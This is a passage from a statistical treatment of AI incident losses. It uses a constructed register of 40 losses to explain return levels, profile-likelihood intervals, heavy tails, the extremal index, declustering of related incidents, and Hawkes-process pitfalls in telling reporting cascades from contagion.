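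Increasing ξ from 0.04 to 0.96 while holding σ at $2 million raises the 10-year level from about $9.5 million to $88 million. This range shows how sensitive the level is to ξ, but it is not a confidence interval, because it ignores the uncertainty in σ and the correlation between the two estimates. The estimates are negatively correlated because a smaller typical excess with a heavier tail can match the same losses nearly as well. At ξ = 0.96, the best-fitting σ would be about $1.6 million, which lowers the 10-year level to about $69 million.

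A common shortcut, the delta method, combines the standard errors of σ and ξ into one for the return level and extends the interval 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. In the constructed example, this gives an interval of roughly $1.4 million to $49 million. The lower limit is far too low, since losses above $1.4 million occur about four times a year in this register. The 100-year level is $86 million, but its lower limit is minus $71 million. *Inference for extreme values under threshold-based stopping rules* (2019) warns of this contradiction, in which a longer return period has a smaller lower limit than a shorter one.

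Profile likelihood finds the range of return levels that are consistent with the data. The analyst rewrites the model so that the 10-year level x₁₀ replaces σ as a parameter. For each candidate value of x₁₀, the software finds the ξ that fits best and records the log-likelihood. The 95% interval contains every candidate whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum, where 1.92 is half of 3.84, the 95% point of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. If the 40 losses match the fitted curve closely, the interval runs from about $13 million to $114 million.

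The interval is lopsided because the data constrain its lower end more than its upper end. About two of the 40 losses should already be above $13 million, so a much lower 10-year level would contradict the record, but 40 losses are too few to rule out a much heavier tail. The delta method therefore tends to understate how high the 10-year level could be. *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (Belzile and Davison, 2020) found that, in simulations with 20 extreme values, the symmetric 95% interval was about a quarter as wide as the profile interval for two of the distributions.

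These intervals treat λ as known. If the losses are independent, a count of 40 has a standard error of about 16%, and an error of that size in λ would move the 10-year level by only about $2 million.

### When the shape is near 1

As ξ approaches 1, one can no longer estimate the average loss from records. With ξ = 0.9 and σ still at $2 million, half of the excesses are below $1.9 million, but the average excess is $20 million. About three-quarters of that average comes from the largest one in 40 losses, so a register of 40 will usually show a much lower average than the true one. At ξ = 1 or above, the model has no finite average, and the recorded average tends to keep climbing as the register grows.

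Real losses are limited by how much money there is to lose, so when the fitted tail has an infinite average, the true average depends on a ceiling beyond the data. A return level is finite for any ξ, which is one reason to prefer it to an expected annual loss.

Belzile and Davison remark that shape parameters (ξ) of 0.5 or more rarely arise in applications. That may hold for rainfall, but the costs of technological accidents can have heavier tails. *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* (2023) examines 216 incidents and accidents at nuclear power plants, 125 of which cost more than $10 million. The tail is compatible with a ξ of about 1.5, and the paper concludes that the average cost is very likely infinite, though the dataset is small and the plot never really stabilizes.

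Insurers of AI systems would have particular trouble with such a tail. Selling more policies normally makes an insurer safer, because good and bad results average out. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that if one loss can dwarf all the others, each new policy adds exposure to catastrophe faster than it adds premiums to cover it. The paper also reports signs that incidents per unit of AI use are falling while the largest losses are growing. If so, the average loss per incident in past records would be a poor guide to future claims.

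### Rounded and estimated losses

The formulas assume exact losses, but press reports and lawsuits tend to give round ones. Rounding matters most at the threshold. If six reports give a loss of "about $1 million", a threshold of exactly $1 million includes either all six or none, depending on whether the software counts losses equal to the threshold. A threshold between common round numbers is safer. Belzile and Davison suggest treating a rounded value as an interval, so that a reported $5 million enters the likelihood as the probability of a loss between, say, $4.5 million and $5.5 million. Similarly, a loss of "at least $10 million" can enter as the probability of exceeding $10 million.

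Errors in estimating losses are harder to repair, and they don't cancel out. Suppose half of the reported losses are double the true amount and the rest are half the true amount. Far out in a tail with ξ = 0.5, doubling the losses makes incidents above a given size four times as common, and halving them makes those incidents a quarter as common. The average of 4 and 0.25 is about 2.1, so very large losses appear about twice as common as they are, and high return levels are overestimated by nearly 50%. The estimate of ξ may still look reasonable. Ordinal severity ratings don't avoid this problem.

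### Beyond the worst incident on record

The worst of 40 losses would typically be around $20 million to $30 million, so the 10-year level is close to what has already happened, while the 100-year level of $86 million is well above it. *An R Package for Modelling Excess Lifetimes* (2023) calls threshold stability the basis for extrapolating beyond the records. The mathematics is sound, but using it for AI incidents means assuming that whatever produces $5 million losses also produces $80 million losses, only less often. Losses from voice-cloning scams are limited by what the victims can pay, whereas losses from a faulty update to a model that thousands of companies use are not. If the register consists mostly of scams, its tail is a poor guide to losses from such an update.

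Wang tested extrapolation directly by fitting a curve to each model's errors on easy questions and using it to predict how many severe errors the model would make on hard ones. The prediction was too low for 17 of the 21 models, too high for none, and within a factor of 1.5 for only four. The slope of the tail was almost the same for both kinds of question, but models made more errors of every severity on the hard ones. A register of incidents from easy uses of AI could likewise lead to underestimates of severe incidents once people give AI harder work.

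*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) uses a toy model, without data, to argue that AI losses could have heavy tails. In the model, some quantity *a*, perhaps the computing power given to a system or the intensity of attacks on it, varies at random. While *a* is below a critical value *c*, the system stays in a safe state and the loss is zero. Above *c*, the safe state disappears, the system jumps to a different one, and the loss depends on how far it jumps.

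A loss that depends on how far a variable a exceeds a critical value c can have a heavy tail in two ways. In the first, the loss is greatest just past c and equals (a − c)^(−k) for some positive k. A loss above y then requires a to exceed c by less than y^(−1/k). The probability of this is roughly proportional to the width of that interval, so it falls as y^(−1/k), which gives a Pareto tail with ξ = k even if a has an ordinary distribution. In the second, the loss grows as a moves further past c, as (a − c)^k. A very large loss then requires a very large a, and the loss has a Pareto tail only if a has one.

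Perrier conflates these two cases in the theorem. He equates a loss above y with a exceeding c by a margin η(y) that shrinks to zero as y grows, and infers that controlling the chance of a huge loss is effectively the same as controlling the chance of crossing c at all. But if the margin shrank to zero, the chance of an arbitrarily large loss would approach the chance of crossing c, when it should approach zero. In the formula Perrier then derives for the tail, the margin grows with y. So the model describes conditions under which threshold effects would produce heavy tails, and whether AI systems meet them is an open question. The first case seems strange for AI, since the worst outcomes would come from barely crossing c. The second is easier to believe, because computing power and numbers of users vary by orders of magnitude.

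A threshold could matter even without a Pareto tail, by adding a rare second kind of incident. Another paper by Perrier, *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025), models this as a mixture in which most outcomes follow a curve fitted to existing data and a small fraction follow one with a much heavier tail. In Perrier's example, experts choose the fraction and the shape of the heavier tail, to be revised as data arrive.

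In the constructed example, the fitted curve puts losses above $100 million at about one every 130 years. Suppose that, in addition to these, one incident in 200 crosses some threshold and costs more than $100 million. Losses above $100 million would then occur about every 31 years, but a register of 40 incidents would have an 82% chance of containing none that crossed the threshold. No plot or interval in this section would show that the curve underestimates how often such losses occur.

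### Large terrorist attacks as a precedent

People have fitted tails to data on deliberate human harm before. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) used the record of other attacks to estimate how likely an attack as deadly as that of 11 September 2001 had been. Their database covered 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007, and they measured severity in deaths. After they removed the New York attack, which killed 2,749 people by their count, the largest remaining attack had killed about 500.

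Clauset and Woodard set their threshold at ten deaths, using an algorithm that minimises the largest gap between the fitted and observed distributions. Above that threshold, a power law fitted well, with an exponent that corresponds to a ξ of about 0.71. Two thinner-tailed distributions also fitted well, and statistical tests could not distinguish between the three, so they reported results for all of them. For each distribution, they resampled the data 10,000 times, refitted the tail and calculated the chance of at least one attack that deadly over the whole period.

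| Tail model | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, threshold re-estimated each time | 35% | 18–67% |
| Power law, threshold fixed at ten deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

About 8% of the attacks in the last ten years of the data killed at least ten people, which suggests that these fits used around a thousand exceedances. Even so, the estimated probability varied by a factor of three depending on the tail model. That was precise enough for their purpose, because the attack was not a statistical outlier under any of the models, but it would be much less adequate for setting an insurance premium. The headline range of 11–35% also leaves out some of their results. When they fitted attacks with different weapons separately and combined the estimates, the probability rose to 56%.

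Their forecasts for 2012 to 2021 depended even more on the assumed number of attacks. With 400 deadly attacks a year, the chance of another on that scale was 4–12%, depending on the tail model. With 2,000 a year it was 19–46%, and with 10,000 it was 64–94%. Recorded attacks had risen from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, so all three scenarios were plausible.

The paper appeared with several critical discussions. According to Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, the discussants questioned whether terrorist attacks are independent and come from one unchanging distribution. The same worry applies to AI incidents. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, tested the intervals on simulated data. The 90% intervals contained the true probability about 90% of the time in four of the six set-ups, but only 64% and 71% of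 the time in the other two. In one of those two, the data followed a generalized Pareto distribution and the algorithm chose the threshold. It tended to set the threshold too low, which made the estimated tail too heavy. Each simulated dataset had 1,000 events, so intervals estimated from a register of 40 deserve even less trust.

### What people have fitted to AI incidents

*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) contains the nearest thing to a published tail fit for AI incidents. It groups 264,776 news reports into 54,386 incidents and fits a power law to the number of reports per incident. The exponent is about 2.53, which would correspond to a ξ of about 0.65. This measures how unevenly the press covers incidents, not how much harm they do, and a deepfake of a celebrity may get more coverage than a fatal software fault.

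Even as a measure of coverage, the tail may be too thin because the largest incidents may be undercounted. The largest has 151 reports, and the software compared each report with only the 150 most similar ones on each of two measures, so this limit may well have lowered the highest counts. The software also tends to split one incident into several. On a test set with 351 real incidents, it produced 476.

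Other researchers have applied extreme-value methods to AI systems under test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) takes the probability that each query draws out some unwanted behaviour and extrapolates to the highest probability among a much larger number of queries. That could help estimate how often a model will misbehave in wide use, but not how much damage would follow.

Insurance researchers have mostly looked for substitute data. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) reports that AI catastrophes have produced too few losses to estimate how strongly extreme losses coincide, and describes borrowing from cloud outages, software supply-chain incidents and faulty model releases as the only way forward. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) compares its loss categories with 10,037 public cyber incidents, but does not estimate claim rates for AI agents from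 them. That caution seems right for rates, but borrowing the shape of the tail is more defensible, since an analyst with 40 AI losses could at least check whether a ξ taken from cyber losses falls inside the interval estimated from the AI losses.

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, recommends tail measures only where there is a defensible loss distribution. Otherwise it recommends a stress scenario, which is a severe but plausible event with its assumptions listed and no probability attached. By that standard, the constructed register would support a 10-year level, as long as the analyst reports the whole interval from $13 million to $114 million. Instead of estimating a 100-year level, the analyst could more honestly describe a particular disaster, such as one faulty update reaching every large customer on the same day, and add up its cost.

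## Grouping related incidents into clusters

The interval of $13 million to $114 million for the 10-year level assumes that the 40 losses in the constructed register are independent. Suppose instead that they fall into 20 clusters, typically of two losses each. One faulty model update might have caused both losses, or one successful fraud might have inspired another. The register then holds less evidence than 40 independent losses would, and how much less depends on what the losses in a cluster have in common.

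If related losses share only their timing, the 40 severities are still 40 separate draws from the tail, and the standard error of the shape ξ stays at 0.24. But the standard error of the count rises from 16% to 22% if the losses come in 20 pairs, because chance then adds or removes two losses at a time. If the two losses in a pair are also about equally large, the second adds almost no information about the tail. The standard error of ξ is then that of 20 losses, about 0.34, and the 95% interval runs from −0.16 to 1.16, which includes both tails with an upper limit and tails with an infinite average.

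### The extremal index

The usual measure of clustering is the extremal index, θ. *Modelling Time Series Extremes* (Chavez-Demoulin and Davison, 2012) explains it, drawing partly on a 1983 book by Leadbetter, Lindgren and Rootzén. If a single value stays below x with probability F(x), the largest of n independent values stays below x with probability F(x)^n. In a stationary series where nearby values depend on one another, that probability is about F(x)^(nθ) for high x, as if the maximum were taken over nθ independent values.

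Independent series have θ = 1, and the average number of exceedances in a cluster is 1/θ. One can also read θ as the chance that an exceedance is the last in its cluster. Each cluster has one last exceedance, so if clusters average two exceedances, half of all exceedances are last and θ is 0.5.

For a register of incidents, write H̄(x) for the share of exceedances of u that also exceed x, which comes from the fitted generalized Pareto distribution. The expected number of losses above x in T years is λT·H̄(x). If they are independent, the chance of none is exp(−λT·H̄(x)). Clustering raises that probability to the power θ, so

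P(no exceedance of x in T years) ≈ exp(−θλT·H̄(x)).

Chavez-Demoulin and Davison apply this to a 100-year event, which happens ten times in a millennium on average, whatever θ is. When θ = 1/10, the ten tend to occur together, and the chance of a century without any is about 90%, compared with 37% when θ = 1.

### Grouping by time

The runs method, which Smith and Weissman proposed in 1994, is the simplest way to find clusters. As *Statistical Inference for Extremes of Stationary Processes* describes it, the analyst chooses a threshold and a minimum gap. An exceedance starts a new cluster if at least that much time has passed since the previous exceedance. The estimate of θ is the number of clusters divided by the number of exceedances.

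Suppose that two years of the constructed register contain ten losses above $1 million. Their invented dates are 10 January, 15 January, 5 February, 25 June, 13 July, 21 September, 23 September, 28 October and 24 November of the first year, and 10 September of the second.

| Minimum gap (constructed example) | Clusters with more than one loss | Number of clusters | Estimated θ |
|---|---|---|---|
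| 7 days | 10 and 15 January; 21 and 23 September | 8 | 0.8 |
| 30 days | 10 January to 5 February; 25 June and 13 July; 21 and 23 September; 28 October and 24 November | 5 | 0.5 |

With a gap of six weeks, the September losses would also join those of October and November, and θ would fall to 0.4.

Some of these clusters are probably coincidences. At five losses a year, about 34% of gaps would be 30 days or shorter even if the losses were independent, so we should expect about three such gaps out of nine. The register has five, and the chance of five or more is about 15%. The evidence is better for all 40 losses. If a 30-day gap sorts them into 20 clusters, then 20 of the 39 gaps are short, compared with an expected 13, which would happen by chance about 2% of the time. But the runs method would still exaggerate the clustering, because with a 30-day gap it would give independent losses a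 θ of about 0.67 instead of 1. (The calculations below take 0.5 as the true value.)

This is less of a problem for storms, which last hours or days and can come weeks apart. For wave records, TU Delft's *Peak Over Threshold (POT)* suggests gaps from a few hours to 72 hours, depending on how long local storms last. The equivalent for AI incidents would be the time a shared cause usually stays active, such as the time a company takes to fix a flaw or the length of a typical scam campaign. An analyst who doesn't know that time should report θ for several gap lengths.

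### Estimating θ from the gaps

As Ferro and Segers (2003), in *Inference for clusters of extreme values*, point out, the choice of grouping method often has a large effect on what analysts conclude about clusters. They showed that one can estimate θ before grouping anything. Their intervals estimator relies on a result about the gaps between exceedances of a high threshold. Measure each gap in units of the average gap. With probability θ, an exceedance is the last in its cluster and the wait for the next one is exponential with mean 1/θ. Otherwise the next exceedance follows so soon that the gap is effectively zero. The average gap is then θ × 1/θ = 1, and the average squared gap is θ × 2/θ² = 2/θ. Hence

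θ = 2 × (average gap)² / (average squared gap).

The more unequal the gaps, the lower the estimate. For gaps T₁, …, T_N in whole days, the version that the book *Extremes and Recurrence in Dynamical Systems* (2016) prints as a short program makes small corrections:

θ = 2[Σ(Tᵢ − 1)]² / [N Σ(Tᵢ − 1)(Tᵢ − 2)].

The estimate from the ten invented dates is 0.73. The method then treats the longest 73% of the gaps, here about seven of the nine, as breaks between clusters. Only the gaps of two and five days remain inside clusters. This gives the same eight clusters as the runs method with a 7-day gap, but nobody has to choose the 7 days. Ten dates are far too few for a reliable estimate. Leaving out the last loss, which came after a gap of 290 days, raises it to 0.91.

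The K-gaps estimator from *Model misspecification in peaks over threshold analysis* (Süveges and Davison, 2010) subtracts K days from every gap, setting gaps of K days or less to zero, and finds the θ that makes the results most probable. For the ten dates, it gives 0.80 with K = 7 and 0.51 with K = 30, almost the same as the runs method. The analyst still has to choose a number of days, because the estimate depends on K.

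Süveges and Davison add a test of that choice. If the model is right, two ways of calculating how precisely the data determine θ should give similar results. If the results differ greatly, the threshold or K may be too low, or the series may not be stationary. In one simulated series with a true θ of 0.25, the test indicated a problem at most thresholds when K was 5 or less, and those were the settings where the estimate of θ was much too high. The approximation behind the test is good for 80 or more exceedances. With fewer, the test tends to miss problems, so passing it would be only mild reassurance for a register of 40.

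K-gaps performed better than the intervals estimator in Süveges and Davison's simulations when K was suitable. Fawcett and Walshaw (2016), in *Sea-surge and wind speed extremes*, also found K-gaps slightly better, but they used the best value of K, which an analyst with real data may not know. They recommend the intervals estimator because it is automatic. For AI incidents, it seems sensible to use both and to distrust any estimate of θ that depends on one long quiet spell.

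### Grouping by cause

Dates alone can't show whether two incidents are related. Suppose investigators trace three of the ten losses, those of 5 February, 25 June and the second September, to the same flaw, and find no links between the others. Grouping by cause then gives eight clusters and a θ of 0.8, as the 7-day gap did, but the losses are grouped differently. Losses up to 19 months apart now share a cluster, while those of 21 and 23 September are in separate clusters.

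Incidents may share a model, a flaw, a supplier or a campaign, and the clusters depend on which of these counts as a common cause. If a few companies' models underlie most AI products, grouping by model would put nearly all incidents into a handful of clusters, and most of the incidents in each would have nothing else in common. A better rule might be to group incidents when a single repair or arrest would have prevented all of them. Under that rule, the common cause is usually a specific flaw or campaign, and it is a supplier only when the supplier's own failure caused the damage.

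This rule requires information that outsiders often lack. Investigators also look hardest for links after a famous incident, so its cluster may appear larger than others. A register with one row per AIID incident number would miss related events that editors filed as variants.

Clusters that last for months are also hard to reconcile with the formula with θ, which assumes that exceedances far enough apart in time are almost independent. *Threshold selection for extremal index estimation* (2020) notes that the justification for the intervals estimator assumes a series in which dependence stops after a fixed number of steps. Chavez-Demoulin and Davison consider long-range dependence between extremes implausible in most fields, with genetic data a possible exception. AI may be another, since a flaw in a widely used model could go unfixed for a long time. Groups based on cause are therefore more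 useful for judging how much independent evidence a register contains than for estimating θ.

Sometimes a shared condition explains clusters in time even though nobody recorded it, as Towe and colleagues argue for floods. *Statistical Inference for Extremes of Stationary Processes* has an example from the FTSE 100 share index. Using squared daily returns and a gap of ten days, it sorts 429 exceedances into 134 clusters, so θ is 0.31. After the returns are rescaled by the market's volatility around each date, θ rises to about 1. Changing volatility could well explain the clusters, but the evidence is weakened by how each day's volatility was calculated. The window included the day itself, so an extreme day would reduce its own rescaled return and those of nearby days.

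### What clustering does to the 10-year level

In the constructed register, one loss in 50 exceeds $25.3 million. At five losses a year, a loss that large occurs once a decade on average. Clustering does not change this average. It can change the chance that a decade has at least one such loss, but only if the very severe losses cluster too.

Assume first that severities within a cluster rise together, so that a cluster with one loss above $25.3 million usually has another and θ is still 0.5 at that level. Clusters that reach $25.3 million then come every 20 years, with two such losses in each on average. The chance of at least one in ten years is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%, compared with 63% under independence. If we now take the return period to be the time between clusters, the 10-year level is the x for which θλT·H̄(x) = 1. This replaces λT = 50 in the return-level formula with 25, and the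 level falls to

1 + 4 × (√25 − 1) = $17.0 million.

Now assume that severities within a cluster are unrelated. Each loss has a 1-in-50 chance of exceeding $25.3 million, so two losses that large are unlikely in the same cluster. How often a cluster contains at least one depends on how cluster sizes vary. Suppose they follow a branching process, in which each incident directly triggers 0.5 others on average and each of those can trigger more. The average cluster size is then 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, as before.

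Let p be the chance that a single loss exceeds x, and q the chance that a cluster contains at least one such loss. A cluster has none only if its first loss stays below x and so does every loss in the smaller clusters that the first one sets off. If the number of incidents that each one triggers follows a Poisson distribution, this gives

1 − q = (1 − p) exp(−0.5q).

When p = 0.02, q is 0.0389. With 2.5 clusters a year, a cluster reaches $25.3 million about once every 10.3 years, and grouping the losses hardly changes this return period.

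| Constructed example | Independent losses | Clusters, severities rise together | Clusters, severities unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years between clusters reaching $25.3 million | 10 | 20 | 10.3 |
| Chance of at least one in ten years | 63% | 39% | 62% |
| 10-year level, $ million | 25.3 | 17.0 | 24.9 |

An analyst who estimates θ at the $1 million threshold and assumes that it stays the same at higher thresholds could therefore understate the 10-year return level by about a third. That error is small compared with the width of the interval for that level. Clustering matters much more for the risk in the weeks after a major incident.

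### Checking whether the worst incidents cluster

The direct check is to raise the threshold, keep the same gap length, and see whether θ changes. The table shows the expected number of clusters above each threshold in the constructed register.

| Threshold, $ million (constructed example) | Losses above it | Clusters if severities rise together | Clusters if severities are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
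| 1 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 18 | 9 | 12 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| 9 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

θ stays near 0.5 if severities rise together and climbs towards 1 if they are unrelated. But at $5 million the analyst has only ten losses to distinguish five clusters from eight, and a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

A shuffling test makes somewhat better use of the data. The analyst keeps the 40 dates fixed, randomly reassigns the 40 severities among them several thousand times, and each time counts the clusters that contain a loss above $5 million. If the real register has fewer such clusters than nearly all of the shuffled ones, large losses tend to occur together. Chavez-Demoulin and Davison describe a similar use of shuffling for the extremogram, a plot of the probability of another extreme value one step after an extreme, two steps after, and so on. One weakness is that steady growth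 in losses over the eight years would also put large losses near each other.

Other fields offer no safe default assumption about whether extreme events cluster. Bortot and Gaetan (2016), in *Latent process modelling of threshold exceedances in hourly rainfall series*, report that dependence in rainfall often weakens as the threshold rises, and the most extreme falls seem to approach independence. In finance, according to Chavez-Demoulin and Davison, two standard families of models produce volatile periods, but only one of them produces clusters of extremes. They prefer that one for Google's share price, where large movements in either direction clustered over about five days.

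For AI incidents, whether θ stays low at the highest levels probably depends on the mechanism. Losses from copied voice-cloning scams should be nearly unrelated in size, because victims differ in how much they can pay. A faulty update could cost many large companies a lot at once, so θ might well stay low. This is another reason to fit the two kinds of incident separately when there are enough of them.

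### Keeping only the worst incident in each cluster

Analysts commonly keep only the worst exceedance in each cluster, called the peak, and fit the generalized Pareto distribution to the peaks as though they were independent, which lets them use the usual standard errors. Chavez-Demoulin and Davison explain that this is justified in theory because, above very high thresholds, a cluster's peak has the same distribution as any other exceedance. In the constructed register, this holds if the losses in each cluster are equal but not if they are unrelated, because a peak is then the largest of several draws and is nearly twice as likely as an ordinary loss to exceed $25.3 million.

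In *Improved estimation for temporally clustered extremes*, Fawcett and Walshaw (2007) tested the practice of fitting cluster peaks on simulated data. They found that it can seriously bias both the fitted parameters and the return levels, with every grouping method they tried and for every type of tail. Their analysis of sea surges in southwest England also suggested that fitting peaks underestimates the levels for long return periods, so a sea wall designed from those estimates could be too low.

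Fawcett and Walshaw's simpler alternative is to fit the distribution to all the exceedances and then widen the standard errors to allow for the dependence. Fitting to all the exceedances reduced the bias to negligible levels. In *Estimating return levels from serially dependent extremes* (2012), they later combined this fit with an estimate of θ and obtained more accurate and more precise return levels, provided that they estimated θ well. Their approach also avoids having to decide exactly where each cluster begins and ends.

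Using all exceedances instead of only the peaks can make estimates much more precise. In a 2016 paper, Fawcett and Walshaw estimated the 50-year sea surge at Newlyn in Cornwall. The 95% interval was 0.80 to 2.09 metres using peaks and 0.71 to 1.02 metres using all exceedances. They calculated the two intervals by different methods, so the extra data may not account for all of the improvement.

The advantage of fitting all exceedances rather than only cluster peaks is probably smaller for AI incidents, for two reasons. Each series in the 2016 simulations had 10,000 observations and about 500 exceedances, more than twelve times the 40 in the constructed register. The advantage also grew with the return period, and at ten years, the shortest period tested, fitting only peaks gave no larger overall error. Still, using all 40 losses looks like the better choice, because the interval is already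 so wide and fitting only peaks would discard half of them.

*Likelihood-Based Inference for Time Series Extremes* (Northrop, 2026) provides a package that corrects the uncertainty by adjusting the likelihood for dependence within clusters, and that also gives a K-gaps estimate of θ. Another option is the block bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole stretches of the record and refits the model each time. Eight years of data contain only eight yearly blocks, so for the constructed register it would probably be better to resample the 20 clusters, keeping the losses in each one together. The analyst could then report the 10-year level twice, once with θ = 0.5 and once with θ = 1, unless the data show which is closer.

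### The harm that peaks leave out

In December 1999, rain caused destruction and around 30,000 deaths in Venezuela. Süveges and Davison examined the record from Maiquetía airport, where three consecutive days brought 120, 410 and 290 millimetres. The 410 millimetres was almost three times the previous maximum in about 40 years, but the destruction came from all three days of rain. An analyst who kept only the peak would discard half of the 820 millimetres that fell.

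Grouping the exceedances also didn't make the peak easier to predict. Süveges and Davison fitted the earlier data at two thresholds, both with K set to three days. Neither fit looked poor, yet one put the return period of 410 millimetres at about 600 years and the other at 30 million years. They suspect that the record mixes different kinds of storm.

The average loss in the constructed register is $5 million, so 40 losses should total about $200 million. If the losses within each cluster are equal, the 20 peaks make up half of that. If the losses within each cluster are unrelated and cluster sizes follow the branching process, the average peak is about $7.1 million and the peaks make up roughly 70% of the total. Keeping only the peaks leaves out between 30% and 50% of the harm in these cases. A regulator comparing two years might see the same number of clusters with the same peaks and miss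 that one year had three times as many victims.

A company or insurer that has to pay for every incident would do better to add up the losses in each cluster and fit a tail to the totals. For example, if the register consisted of pairs of equal losses, clusters with an individual loss above $25.3 million would occur every 20 years, but clusters with total losses above $25.3 million would occur about every six years.

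## Telling a reporting cascade from real contagion

Declustering groups related losses, but it doesn't show why they appeared together. Suppose nine losses above $1 million enter the constructed register in the six weeks after a major incident, when the usual rate of five a year would give about 0.6. The risk over the next six weeks depends on the cause. If editors recorded a loss twice, or found old losses because they were searching harder, the risk hasn't changed. If the losses come from one flaw, or from people copying the first incident, the risk stays high until somebody fixes the flaw or the copying stops.

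### Four explanations and what they predict

| Explanation | Event dates | Severity mix | Independent records | Causal links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated reports of one incident | The same, or nearly | The same loss again | One entry | Every report describes one event |
| Reporting cascade | Spread over the months or years before | More small incidents | No rise | None between the incidents |
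| Common cause | Close together while the cause is active, sometimes from before the major incident | Similar, if the cause does similar damage each time | A rise | Each incident leads back to the same flaw, supplier or campaign |
| Contagion | After the incident that set it off | Depends on who imitates it | A rise | A route from one incident to the next, such as a copied method |

More than one explanation can be true of the same cluster. A famous fraud can prompt journalists to look for older cases and also give other criminals the idea. Even the people who keep a database can start a reporting cascade. Abraham and colleagues recount that in 2026 a post on the AI Incident Database's blog called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model", and that four days later the Guardian reported that a study had found such fraud on an industrial scale. Coverage like that could easily bring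 more victims forward, whether or not fraud has increased.

The severity mix helps distinguish the two because a reporting cascade mostly adds incidents that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, and these tend to be small. Suppose editors normally find 90% of losses above $5 million and 40% of smaller ones, but find all of them in the month after a major incident. Recorded large losses then rise by about a tenth and recorded small losses by 150%, even if actual harm hasn't changed. Contagion would raise both by the same proportion if imitators did as much damage as anyone else. But imitators may be less skilled than the people they copy, so a rise mainly in small losses doesn't rule out contagion.

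Event dates are most useful around major incidents. In a stationary series, the month after an ordinary incident has as many incidents on average as the month before, even if every incident triggers others, because each pair of incidents within a month of each other is counted once as "after" and once as "before". Comparing the two months can therefore reveal contagion only around incidents that should trigger more than most. If people imitate famous incidents, the extra incidents should come afterwards, whereas a shared condition will often raise the number both before and after.

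### Why counts cannot decide

A common cause is one form of uneven risk, in which some periods are more dangerous than others for reasons unrelated to earlier incidents. Uneven risk is hard to tell from contagion. Greenwood and Yule met this problem in 1920 when they studied accidents among munitions workers, and Feller pointed out in 1943 that uneven risk and contagion can produce exactly the same distribution of counts.

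To see how, take uneven risk first. Each year has its own rate of losses, drawn from a gamma distribution with mean m and shape r, where a smaller r means more uneven years. Within a year the losses are independent. The yearly count then follows a negative binomial distribution, which has more very quiet and very busy years than the Poisson. Its mean is m and its variance is

m + m²/r.

Suppose instead that all years are alike but losses are contagious. Each year starts with a rate a, and every loss adds b to the rate for the rest of that year, so the rate after k losses is a + bk. The yearly count is again negative binomial, with mean (a/b)(e^b − 1) and variance e^b times the mean. If r = a/b and m = r(e^b − 1), each yearly count has the same probability as under uneven risk.

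In the constructed register, the mean yearly count m is 5. With r = 5, the variance of the yearly counts is 10, twice what a Poisson process would give. Contagion produces the same distribution of yearly counts if the rate starts at about 3.5 losses a year and each loss adds about 0.7 to that rate. Under both explanations, 3% of years have no losses and 9% have ten or more, so yearly totals cannot distinguish them, even with a thousand years of data.

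Exact dates would help in this case, because the contagious losses tend to come late in the year. But another contagious process matches even the dates. Under uneven risk, someone who has seen k losses in the first t years since the start of January should estimate the current rate as (r + k)/(r/m + t), which here is (5 + k)/(1 + t). After three losses by the end of January, the estimate is 7.4 a year instead of 5. It rises because three early losses are evidence of a bad year, even though no loss caused another. If losses did cause the rate to follow this formula, any given set of dates would be as likely as under uneven risk, and only information from outside the series could distinguish the two.

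The distinction matters a lot to a regulator deciding whether to keep the details of an attack secret, because secrecy would prevent further losses only if people were copying the attack. It may not matter to an insurer setting next month's reserves, since the risk after a bad month is higher either way.

### How a changing background looks like triggering

*A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications* (Reinhart, 2017) describes three families of models that correspond fairly well to these explanations. In a Cox process, the event rate varies at random, which is uneven risk. In a cluster process, centres that are usually unobserved each produce a group of events, as a hidden common cause would. In a self-exciting process, some events come from a background rate and earlier events trigger the rest, which is contagion. The basic self-exciting model has a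 constant background rate, so an analyst who fits it to data with uneven risk will mistake the unevenness for contagion.

Over periods much longer than the triggering effect lasts, a self-exciting process with branching ratio n has counts whose variance is 1/(1 − n)² times their mean. The yearly counts above have a variance of twice their mean, which gives a rough estimate for n of 1 − 1/√2, or 0.29. This would imply that earlier losses triggered 29% of all losses, but if the extra variance comes from uneven risk, the true figure is zero.

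Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, found much larger errors in simulations of financial trading. They counted the price changes in an S&P 500 futures contract on each trading day from 1998 to 2012, then simulated days with the same average counts but with every change independent of the others. When they fitted self-exciting models with a constant background rate to two months at a time, the estimates of n were around 1, the value at which each event triggers one more on average.

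Another simulation joined two series that each had a true branching ratio of 0.5. The estimate for the joined series was 0.9 when the background rates differed by 40%, and 1 when they differed by 60%. Joining series with the same background rate but branching ratios of 0.5 and 0.3 gave an estimate of 0.8, which is higher than either true value. Events in the busier half of a joined series are closer together than the overall average would suggest, and a model with a constant background rate can reproduce this only through triggering.

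These series had far more events than any incident register. In the joined series, the triggering effect faded slowly, so slow changes in the rate could be counted as triggering. This should happen less in a model where the effect fades within two weeks, although Filimonov and Sornette report high estimates of triggering from Poisson processes with changing rates, whatever the form of the effect. With 40 losses, random error might well hide the bias without removing it.

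Badly recorded dates can produce the same error. Filimonov and Sornette also simulated independent trades that an exchange released in one-second batches of about seven, and spread the trades in each batch over intervals as short as a millisecond. The estimated n was about 0.86, both for these trades and for trades with a true n of 0.5, so the estimate reflected only the size of the batches. Disclosure dates for AI incidents can come in similar batches.

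### What a better background can repair

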